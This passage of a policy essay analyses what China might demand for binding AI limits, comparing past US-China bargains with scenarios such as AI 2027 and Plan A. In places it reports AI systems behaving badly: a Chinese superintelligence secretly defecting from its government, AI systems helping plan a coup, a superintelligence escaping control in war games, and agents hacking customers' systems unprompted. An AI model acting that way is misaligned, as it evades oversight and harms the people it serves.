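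In May 2004, just before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China also agreed to build a second power reactor in Pakistan. The group's rules would have barred the sale, but it exempted existing contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a 2015 update of Kan's report, describes how Beijing later justified two more reactors by citing a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. If an AI limit had a start date, developers in both countries would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs before that date.

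### Fentanyl and a police laboratory

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Chinese companies supply many of the chemicals used to make it. Beijing stopped cooperating against drug trafficking in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese officials later told the Wall Street Journal that for cooperation to resume, Washington "must first remove the sanctions" on a police forensic institute, according to a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). The Commerce Department had put the institute on its Entity List in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

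Washington removed a Chinese institute from its sanctions list on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The State Department's spokesman called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on fentanyl, according to *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023). A Commerce Department official later testified that China had been unwilling to cooperate until the institute came off the list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. China had made its cooperation conditional on an unrelated demand, and the United States met it.

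Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times (2023) that the United States was correcting its own past errors with the removal. Chinese commentators did not describe it as a favour, but Beijing still gave something in return. It warned companies against selling the chemicals and shut down some suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and in September 2024 it began controlling three more of the chemicals.

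China has won tariff concessions for cooperating on fentanyl more than once. In December 2018 Xi promised to control all forms of the drug as part of a truce that postponed an American tariff increase, and China did so the following May. In 2025 Trump imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then halved it in return for another promise to stop the flow of chemicals used to make the drug.

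### Rare earths, the H20 and Busan

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shortages shut down production lines in the United States and Europe. Washington also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April, then allowed them again in July after Beijing agreed to resume supplying magnets. In June Bessent denied that Washington was trading chips for rare earths, but in July he called the H20 a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described its release as part of the deal on magnets.

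Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so Washington had conceded something Beijing did not much want. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among specialists that September, one contributor argued that Trump had received "little to nothing" for a series of concessions. That overlooks the magnet supplies Washington obtained, but China had created the magnet shortage a few months earlier.

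In September 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for selling TikTok's American business. Bessent said that China had received "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off", according to the same exchange. Two weeks later the Commerce Department issued the ownership rule. Beijing responded with much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. The episode shows that a promise of restraint does little when the two sides have not listed what it forbids.

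Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington halved the fentanyl tariff and suspended the ownership rule for a year. China promised to suspend its newest controls on rare earths, buy soybeans, and stop retaliating against American chip companies. The White House claimed in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. China's commerce ministry announced only a one-year suspension of the October controls, and the licence requirement from April stayed in place. According to ExecutiveGov's *US, China Reach Trade & Economic Deal*, China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which make exports easier.

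The truce has held so far, with complaints. In September 2026, Bessent said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The two governments extended the truce by two months and agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). China formally extended its pause on the rare earth controls on 9 November (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026), and Washington issued its rule on rented computing power a week later. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

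In *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, Kelly and Hirson attribute the truce to each side's ability to do the other serious economic harm. They add that both are trying to escape their dependence on each other, and that Bessent has promised to reduce America's reliance on Chinese minerals within 18 to 24 months. If he succeeds, Beijing will have less to offer for looser chip controls by late 2027 and might be more willing to offer restraint on AI.

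### Promises without payment

In November 2014 Xi and President Obama announced climate targets together in Beijing. China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and for about 20% of its energy to come from sources other than fossil fuels. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. The United States made no concessions on trade, technology or Taiwan. China already wanted to reduce smog in its cities and sell solar panels abroad, and the peak date it chose let its emissions grow for about 16 more years.

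China is close to meeting its climate targets, and its emissions seem to have levelled off since 2024. The United States left the Paris Agreement twice and missed its own target. Neither government had made its target depend on the other's, so Beijing did not abandon its target when Washington left.

The US–China cyber agreement of September 2015 followed a threat of sanctions. The Obama administration had let reporters know that it was preparing to sanction Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Xi was due in Washington on a state visit and sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to prevent a public quarrel. The two presidents then announced that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. Obama held back the sanctions and made no other concession.

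FireEye, an American security company, found in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had fallen steeply, but that the decline had begun a year before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Trump had started a trade war by then, so Beijing had less to lose by ignoring it. The case suggests that a threat can produce a quick commitment, at least when the promise is hard to check and the leader making it wants a successful visit.

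### Talks that Beijing broke off

In November 2021 the United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, although Washington had not met China's wider demands. Ten weeks earlier, on 1 September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert, which sounded like a refusal to cooperate until relations improved.

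Beijing broke off climate talks in August 2022, along with seven other kinds of contact, in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024, after only one round, it halted nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. These talks resumed on very different terms, if at all.

| What Beijing stopped | When it resumed | What Washington gave |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks, 2022 | Three months later, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | Nothing known |
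| Counter-narcotics work, 2022 | Fifteen months later | Removal of the police institute from the Entity List |
| Military talks, 2022 | From late 2023 | Nothing known |
| Nuclear arms control talks, 2024 | Not while Biden was president | Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan |

Beijing also dropped a demand in the military talks. In 2023 it refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet his American counterpart unless Washington lifted the sanctions it had imposed on him in 2018. Washington kept the sanctions. Xi dismissed Li that October for unrelated reasons, which let Beijing drop the demand without embarrassment, and the military talks resumed soon afterwards. That year Washington refused one demand for sanctions relief and granted the other, and cooperation returned in both cases.

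### The bargains compared

The table leaves out smaller deals such as TikTok. "Exact" means that an outsider could tell from the terms whether a side had done what it promised.

| Agreement | Chinese undertaking | American concession | How specific | How well each side kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, 1992 | Follow the MTCR guidelines | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | China vague, US exact | China shipped missile parts within months; the US lifted the sanctions, then imposed new ones |
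| Missiles, 1994 | Export no missiles above a set range and payload | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | Both exact | China reportedly helped build a missile factory; the US kept its side |
| Nuclear trade, 1997–98 | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Activated the 1985 nuclear agreement | Both exact, but the Chinese text was secret | China mostly kept it until at least 2000; the US kept its side |
| Missiles, 2000 | No help with nuclear-capable missiles, and a published control list | Waived sanctions and resumed satellite licences | China exact on missiles, with no date for the list; US exact | The list came late and exports reportedly continued; the US imposed new sanctions in 2001 |
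| Climate, 2014 | Emissions to peak around 2030 | None, beyond its own target | Both had numbers, neither was binding | China is on course; the US missed its target |
| Cyber, 2015 | No theft of trade secrets for companies | Held back sanctions | Clear rule, no means of checking | China complied for a time; the US held back at first |
| Fentanyl, 2023 | Resume cooperation | Removed the police institute from its list | China vague, US exact | China acted slowly; the US kept its side but added tariffs in 2025 |
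| Rare earths, mid-2025 | Resume exports of magnets | Allowed H20 sales | Neither published full terms | Exports recovered, then China announced wider controls; the US allowed the sales |
| Busan, 2025 | Suspend new mineral controls, buy farm goods | Cut a tariff, suspended the ownership rule | US exact, China exact on soybeans only | Both extended the truce; China fell short on other farm goods, and the US added a chip rule |

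Among the cases where the United States offered something in return, China's best record is on nuclear trade with Iran. Washington waited for China to act, offered something in the same field, and kept the power to refuse each export licence. When Washington made its concessions at once, as in 1992 and 2000, China was slower or less careful. There are too few cases to prove that the timing made the difference, and Iran may have mattered less to Beijing than Pakistan, a close ally. Still, the pattern supports releasing memory chips in instalments after successful inspections.

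### What a binding AI limit would cost by this measure

In six of the seven cases where Washington gave something in return for Chinese cooperation, it mainly removed or waived a penalty less than four years old. In 2023 a Chinese scholar called this the correction of an error, but Beijing still cooperated afterwards. So easing recent controls can help secure cooperation, even if people in China do not see it as a concession. Washington could offer to ease the recent rule on rented computing power. But creating new penalties just to trade them away would be risky, since Beijing responded to the ownership rule with controls on rare earths.

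Washington won modest concessions through linkage. China promised to restrict what its companies sold abroad, to police chemical suppliers, or to lift controls it had just imposed. None of the agreements let American inspectors into China or capped what China could build for itself. A binding AI limit would impose such a cap and probably require some form of American inspection in China.

The 1997 nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for a deal on AI limits, because China gave up a nuclear customer in return for nuclear technology it wanted. A compute cap would be a much larger concession, so China's demands would probably start with lasting access to something it needs for AI, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment, rather than a removal from the Entity List.

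The trade involved is also much larger now. The 1993 missile sanctions affected at most $500 million a year, or a little over $1 billion in today's money. Chinese orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics card alone have a list price above $35 billion. A concession the size of those in the 1990s would hardly matter to Beijing, and Congress would be more likely to block one large enough to matter.

Washington should also expect to make concessions more than once. Beijing received concessions for versions of the same missile promise in 1992, 1994 and 2000, and the Busan truce lapses unless the two sides renew it. If an AI limit lasted only a year, Chinese negotiators could ask for something new at each renewal. A longer agreement would reduce this problem, but Beijing would then want concessions that lasted as long.

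### Cases missing from the comparison

A list of bargains leaves out requests that China refused. In 1997 American officials also wanted China to require international inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear sites before selling it any nuclear items. Beijing refused because it had projects under way in Pakistan and India, and the list does not show what Washington would have had to offer for it to agree.

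The comparison also leaves out promises China made to many countries at once. In 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and sends international inspectors to members' chemical plants. There is no public record that China asked Washington for anything in return. China can therefore accept a binding limit with inspectors when the rules apply equally to everyone and an international body enforces them. But chemical weapons had little military value for China by then, whereas its leaders see AI as militarily important.

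The evidence about compliance comes mostly from American intelligence reports and from researchers working for Congress, which required regular reports on Chinese exports. By Beijing's account, Washington broke its word first by selling the F-16s despite the 1982 communiqué. Wolfsthal, an American arms control analyst, agreed that the sale went against the communiqué. Some terms may be secret, as China's promise on Iran was.

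The United States has asked China once before to cap its strategic weapons, in 2020, when the Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, replied that China would happily take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's size. China had a few hundred warheads and the United States several thousand. Fu did not ask for trade concessions or technology, and China never joined the talks. If Beijing took the same view of AI, it would ask for a limit that left the two countries level, or for enough chips and equipment to catch up before the limit took effect.

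## What China receives in published scenarios of an AI deal

China has never accepted a limit on what it can build at home as part of a deal with Washington, but several American groups have imagined such a deal on AI in detail, including what China would get from it. Their scenarios are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want, because each group wrote both sides' positions. They are better evidence of what supporters of a deal think would win China's agreement, and of what those supporters overlooked.

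### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts month by month how AI might overtake human abilities by the end of the decade. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese developers race ahead and lose control of their systems. The other is more hopeful and includes a deal with China.

Under export controls, the story's China has "about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute" by mid-2026. It smuggles banned chips made in Taiwan, buys older ones, and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. Its leading developer, an invented company called DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one. That forecast was close, since McGuire put the real gap at eight months in 2026.

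In the hopeful ending, American developers slow down to make their AI trustworthy, and by 2028 both countries have superintelligent systems. The Chinese system is weaker because it has had less compute, and it has secretly stopped serving the Chinese government. The American system gives it resources in distant space in return for its cooperation. The two governments also make a treaty to replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only systems the treaty allows. Neither bargain covers Taiwan's status, American sanctions or relief from the export controls.

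The deal in *AI 2027* gives the Chinese government peace, but the compensation goes to its own AI. By 2030 the Communist Party has fallen in a bloodless coup that the AI systems of both countries helped to plan. China's political system is one of Xi's red lines, so a Chinese official would probably read this ending as a reason to refuse any limits until China has caught up. McGuire, by contrast, expects a wide US lead to make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

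### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote a treaty, so its terms have to make the exchange acceptable without a scene in which China bargains. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research, while everyone would keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

Under the draft, China's main gain is the halt, which would erase much of the American lead. China would also help lead the coalition, although it would prefer to work through the UN. In return, it would accept foreign inspection, give up training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, and restrict research into better algorithms. China would not get tariff cuts, removal from blacklists, or concessions on Taiwan.

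How the coalition treats countries outside it could be a problem for Beijing. A halt fails if a company can move its chips to a country that has not signed, so members would pressure outsiders, first with trade restrictions and sanctions, and with force as a last resort. China has spent years condemning such measures when Washington uses them. In its 2023 initiative, China also promised every country an equal right to develop AI, and many of the governments it was courting would start outside the treaty. Chinese negotiators might therefore ask for generous terms for poorer countries that join, such as access to computing power for permitted uses, which Washington could grant more easily than concessions on Taiwan.

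### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which proposes what it calls Plan A. The group calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it did try to predict how China would react. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders make wise choices because the group decided they would, while other governments have to behave believably and try to thwart the United States when it suits them.

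*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that tests whether such deals could survive secret cheating, summarises the schedule. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

Both governments tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They also trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten gives the group's estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

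Alexander notes that something like this licensing already exists, and that Plan A would tighten it and let both countries take part in the audits. The plan would keep a system much like American export controls but give China a share in running it. This would satisfy Beijing's complaint that Washington controls the chip supply alone, but it wouldn't necessarily give Chinese companies more chips.

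Alexander mentions Taiwan only as the home of TSMC. He writes that all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Beijing would object to calling Taiwan any kind of state, and Taipei would be very unlikely to admit Chinese auditors to TSMC's factories.

**Algorithms and time.** After the first pause and a long negotiation, developers resume training under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Every leading company has to publish its algorithms and give outsiders access to its models. The finished weights stay private because terrorists or a secret project could use them. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. The plan is meant to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

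Sharing algorithms would be a large concession. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the LessWrong forum, quotes the authors' view that algorithms are the main advantage AI companies have over their competitors. American companies would give that advantage to Chinese ones, which now have to work out the methods themselves, hire people who know them or distil American models. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that a slowdown late in the process lets the country behind catch up with the leader when AI is already very capable, so China would reach parity when it matters most.

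**Growth.** Plan A slows AI but not the economy. Output roughly doubles every year in the scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The deal also protects China from falling behind economically. Alexander gives an example in which American output grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times what it was at the start. To prevent that, the two countries would confine AI-driven industry to zones that both monitor.

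Chinese leaders might not see all of this as a benefit. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and a party that worries about unrest would have to consider how similarly low employment would affect China.

### What Plan A costs China

China's largest concession would be to declare its computing power, admit foreign auditors and publish its companies' research. It would also have to stop releasing the weights of its most advanced models, which Chinese developers have used to win customers abroad. American companies mostly keep their weights secret already, so they would give up less under this rule.

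China and the United States would also build their new data centres in countries that the other could most easily seize, so that neither could keep its computing power after breaking the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the passage: "China's new datacenters will be in Canada, and America's in Mongolia". If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. China could likewise move to take the American sites in Mongolia. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

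Keeping the chips in Canada would solve a problem Washington has with selling them to China, because Washington could get them back or have them destroyed. Beijing would have much less reason to like the arrangement. It is already wary of depending on American chips, and Washington could cut off chips in Canada far more easily than chips in China. Computing power in Canada would still be worth more to Beijing than none, particularly if it included chips that China cannot buy now.

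The order of events also favours the United States. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing power and the whole world stops training new models. The companies share their algorithms only after further negotiations. China would therefore reveal where its chips are before it received the algorithms, which it wanted most, and the Americans would still have the better models during the pause. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares the politics with the late 1940s and says the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, was not hopelessly far from working. But the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave them up. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for at least some algorithms on the day the inspectors arrived.

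Plan A also caps robots, because robots could build factories and weapons as fast as AI could design them. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes terms that let robot and computing production grow at most fourfold each year. In 2032 the American allowance is 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate, because no rule for dividing the allowance looks natural to both countries. A per-person allowance would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to an allowance based on what each country already had. The two countries would also argue about what counts as a robot.

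The United States, by contrast, has the advantage in chips. If it had ten times as many as China and both countries quadrupled their stock every year, it would still have ten times as many in 2040. The shared ceiling would make the best models in both countries equally capable, but American companies could run ten copies for every Chinese one. China would therefore still have reason to want memory and chipmaking equipment after signing Plan A, perhaps more than before, because the number of copies would then determine which country was ahead. The obvious trade, which the agreement would allow, would be for China to accept a lower allowance of robots in exchange for a higher allowance of chips.

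### Why the authors expect China to agree

*AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that without a deal, a few American companies and officials would end up with enormous power. In 2029, when the scenario's negotiations begin, the United States has better AI and much more computing power, which keeps widening its lead in AI. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's conclusion that China is an actor "in whom power would not concentrate by default". Alexander writes that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Chinese leaders also share American fears about losing control of AI and about the disruption it would cause.

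This argument suggests that China could accept the deal without concessions outside AI. If Beijing expects to lose, a draw is already a gain, and it doesn't need a promise on Taiwan as well. But the argument requires the gap to be large, growing and visible to Beijing, and each of these is open to doubt.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, disputes this step. It says China leads the United States in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, rare earths, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and is only about eight months behind in AI models. The post leaves open whether the American lead in AI will grow, whether it would bring the United States dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would notice if it did. It argues that it would be strange for a confident rising power to decide within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could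 save it.

A member of the Plan A team replied under the post and conceded much of this. The reply said that the argument for why China would want a deal would be "significantly" undermined if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. It added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind generally does. This matters as much for what China would ask for as for whether it would want a deal. If China had drawn level, a deal would mean giving up its chance of winning, and a tie would no longer be a gain. China could also ask for more if Washington were more anxious for a deal. Plan A's argument that China would accept AI benefits alone therefore holds only while China is well behind.

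Events in 2026 give these scenarios some support. According to Lee, Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model and later came to fear it. But Beijing then agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and did not ask for a cap on the American models that worried it.

### The authors' odds

Friedman reports that the authors individually gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 percent.

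Together, these figures imply a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and it is still working ten years later. The deal has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. If the risk of collapse were the same each year, an adopted deal would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting that long.

China is only one reason for the low odds. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan as predicting strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage over competitors. Anthropic's policy paper on China calls for a longer American lead, roughly the opposite of what Plan A proposes.

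### The three bargains compared

| | *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China gets | Peace, while its AI gets resources in space | An end to most of the American lead, and joint leadership of the coalition | American algorithms, time to catch up, a share in controlling the chip supply |
| What China gives | Its existing AI chips, and in the end its government | Large training runs, research on better algorithms, access for inspectors | Secrecy, open release of its best models, data centres in Canada, a cap on robots |
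| Export controls | They weaken China before the deal but are not part of it | Members track chips together | Licensing continues, with both countries auditing it |
| Relief from blacklists | None | None | None |
| Taiwan | Not in the bargain | No concession on its status | The home of TSMC, and otherwise absent |

All three scenarios leave out the requests that Chinese officials have made most often. AI specialists wrote the scenarios to solve a problem with AI, so the omission is little evidence of whether Beijing would drop those requests. Each scenario does offer China something, and in two of them the United States gives up its lead in what its leaders regard as the most important technology of the century.

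### Narrow, but not free

Plan A treats AI almost in isolation from other issues, as critics of such scenarios complain, but it does offer Beijing something in return for accepting limits. Washington would give China algorithms, time, and a veto over American companies' work. China would probably value these concessions more than the lifting of any sanction.

The plan also gives Canada and Mongolia money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy in return for hosting the data centres. According to Alexander, other governments agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and some of the wealth it creates. The plan evidently accepts that governments want something in return for their consent, and it assumes that AI can be enough to secure China's.

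Haas would have called what China receives substantive, because the agreement itself limits algorithms and computing power. The 1997 nuclear agreement was also narrow, and China kept its side of it better than it kept its promises on missiles. A narrow scope may therefore help a deal, if China receives enough and the two governments can keep other disputes out of it.

The second condition is harder to meet. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that the deal falls apart. One of his examples is New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missile counts, and it expired in 2026. Arms sales to Taiwan have already interrupted China's own arms control talks, and there would be many more such sales during the eleven years of Plan A.

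Under Plan A such a dispute would also be more dangerous. Each country could cripple the other's economy, but only by crippling its own too, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that it could do so for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, for example, Beijing might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would do the same over an unrelated quarrel. Experts would also probably disagree about whether a rival's AI project had become a threat, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

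A threat to leave the deal would also frighten the other side more in 2036 than in 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that countries would build up computing power under the deal, so if it failed, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had ever signed. *Plan A by AI 2040* treats this danger as smaller, since researchers would by then know more about making AI safe. Even so, a government that wanted something on Taiwan or tariffs could wait until 2036 and demand it in return for staying. Plan A might only postpone such demands until the two countries had more to lose.

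The plan has no procedure for keeping such demands out of negotiations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi, and they "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" before Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. Xi could plausibly bring up an arms package in such a call. The blog post objects that international agreements exist to narrow what governments may bargain over, as the WTO's dispute settlement system does, and that countries would hesitate to sign one that didn't.

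The member of the Plan A team answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. The member added that anyone with a better design was welcome to propose it, and that even a loose arrangement of openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present. That is a fair defence of the plan as a way of making AI safer. But as a forecast of what China would ask for, the plan leaves out the moment when the two leaders are most likely to raise other subjects.

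### Friedman's objection

Friedman thinks Plan A wrongly assumes that a shared interest is enough for a deal. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A resolves these disagreements by giving China much of what it would want, but Friedman expects Washington to reject those terms. If Washington instead kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the deal as containment enforced by inspectors. Friedman concludes that verification cannot produce a deal if no terms are acceptable to both sides.

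Tollison and Willett would respond to such a deadlock by adding another issue. Washington might keep part of its lead and offer tariff cuts or chipmaking equipment instead of every algorithm. The package might also help the president win support in Congress if China made a concession on trade too, such as a long-term promise to supply rare earths. A narrow deal gives negotiators fewer ways to compensate a side that gets too little, but it also gives Congress fewer things to object to. The Senate might therefore prefer Plan A's simplicity if it could accept losing the US lead.

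AI Futures Project partly anticipated the charge of naivety. In its announcement, the group describes Plan A as what it thinks should happen and calls it only "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander recalls Kokotajlo explaining that the plan is meant as a minimum standard against which voters can measure other politicians' proposals. But Friedman is right to reply that a scenario that claims to test a policy under pressure cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

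Friedman also doubts that Chinese leaders would change their minds once they understood the danger, as he says Plan A's list of questions and answers suggests they would. They might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as necessary for its own security, and it uses AI to keep order at home. If he is right, no quantity of algorithms would make up for the openness that Plan A requires, and Beijing would first ask for less inspection. It might ask to exempt military sites, as Washington probably would too.

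He also has more practical doubts about timing. The plan calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years. According to its own assessment of verification, much of the necessary work has not begun or is behind schedule. Friedman adds that even a system designed to work without trust requires each side to trust the first count of chips, the inspectors and the body that settles disputes. Chinese negotiators could use the delay, because as long as nobody can verify a cap, they have a respectable reason to refuse one and can keep asking for chips.

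Friedman would start AI cooperation with China on a small scale, with narrow obligations, limited inspections of civilian data centres, concessions that either side could reverse, and agreed notice periods for withdrawal. He also thinks conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile. Chinese officials have asked for relief from these controls, but Plan A leaves it out. A small first exchange, such as some memory chips for the inspection of one data centre, would give each government evidence of whether the other kept its word before they discussed a larger commitment such as a shared ceiling.

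## Would Beijing demand payment for AI limits?

Friedman's small first exchange, some memory chips for one inspection, takes it for granted that China would want something for letting inspectors in. A government that gained from a limit might sign without being paid. Anyone who expects Beijing to name a price is relying on four claims:

1. A binding limit costs China something.
2. That cost is larger than what China gains from the limit in safety and stability.
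3. Washington wants the limit more than Beijing does.
4. Beijing can hold out until Washington pays.

China has reason to accept a limit without asking for anything in return if it would lose nothing, or less than it would gain. It may want concessions but not get them if Washington is indifferent to the limit or Beijing cannot delay an agreement.

### What a limit would cost China

Monitoring hardware would be cheap, adding an estimated 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo about Plan A. China would lose more by giving up large training runs and letting foreigners learn where its chips are, and most by giving up the chance of winning the AI race.

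But a cap may help the country that is behind, which is why Alexander thinks an enforced tie would favour China. Whether Chinese leaders agree depends on how they rate their chances. Suppose they value winning at +10, losing at −10 and a tie at 0. If they think they have a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth +2 to them, so they would lose 2 by accepting a tie. If they put the chance at 45%, racing is worth −1, so they would gain 1 from a tie and would want the cap.

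Kokotajlo, who wants a deal, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese leaders probably still believe time is on their side in AI, military power and the economy, and would not want a deal while they believe this. He expects them to realise eventually that America's advantage in computing power will keep it ahead, but concedes that they may keep hoping for years that they can catch up.

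Even if China's leaders thought they were losing the AI race, they might distrust a deal designed by the leading country to keep the two sides level. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in the magazine article *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces this to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers forced China to open ports and give up territory. Chinese officials fear a deal that would slow the country down or lock it into second place.

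A freeze at today's level would keep China behind, while a shared ceiling above China's level would let it catch up. Chinese negotiators might therefore seek some of the concessions they want in the terms of the limit itself, as Brezhnev did at Vladivostok when he got a high ceiling on missiles. They could ask for a smaller chip allowance for the United States, or a delay of a few years before the cap applied to China.

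### Fear of losing control

China might also want a limit because it fears the technology. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, had told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Singer thinks both countries are now concerned about extreme risks. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Beijing another reason to worry in September, when they reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to.

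This fear would lead China to ask for less only if a treaty relieved it. Beijing can restrain its own developers without Washington, so it needs a treaty only to restrain American developers or to be sure that its own restraint will not leave it behind. *MAD problem* reports that some Chinese commentators suspect that American laboratories use safety as a pretext for controlling the technology and that sharing safety data is a way to steal Chinese secrets. People who believe this would see almost no safety gain in an American-designed cap. Kokotajlo guessed in July that Chinese leaders did not take the loss of control very seriously. Xi's and Ding's public statements are compatible with that guess, because neither committed China to anything.

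A bad AI incident could quickly change whether Beijing demands payment. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games on AI, and in a fair number of them the American and Chinese players agreed to unplug their data centres until they understood what was happening, usually after a superintelligent system had escaped control. The players were not Chinese leaders, so the games are weak evidence about Beijing. Still, a government frightened enough to switch off its data centres is unlikely to ask for memory chips first, though it may not become that frightened until limits are of little use.

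### Which side wants a limit more

China can ask for a lot in return for AI limits only if the United States is keen to have them, and President Trump is not. On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Five days earlier, before meeting Xi, he had written that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)), though Xi's remarks that day suggested otherwise.

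Trump has since softened a little. After the Republicans lost Congress, he signalled some openness to guardrails, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation.

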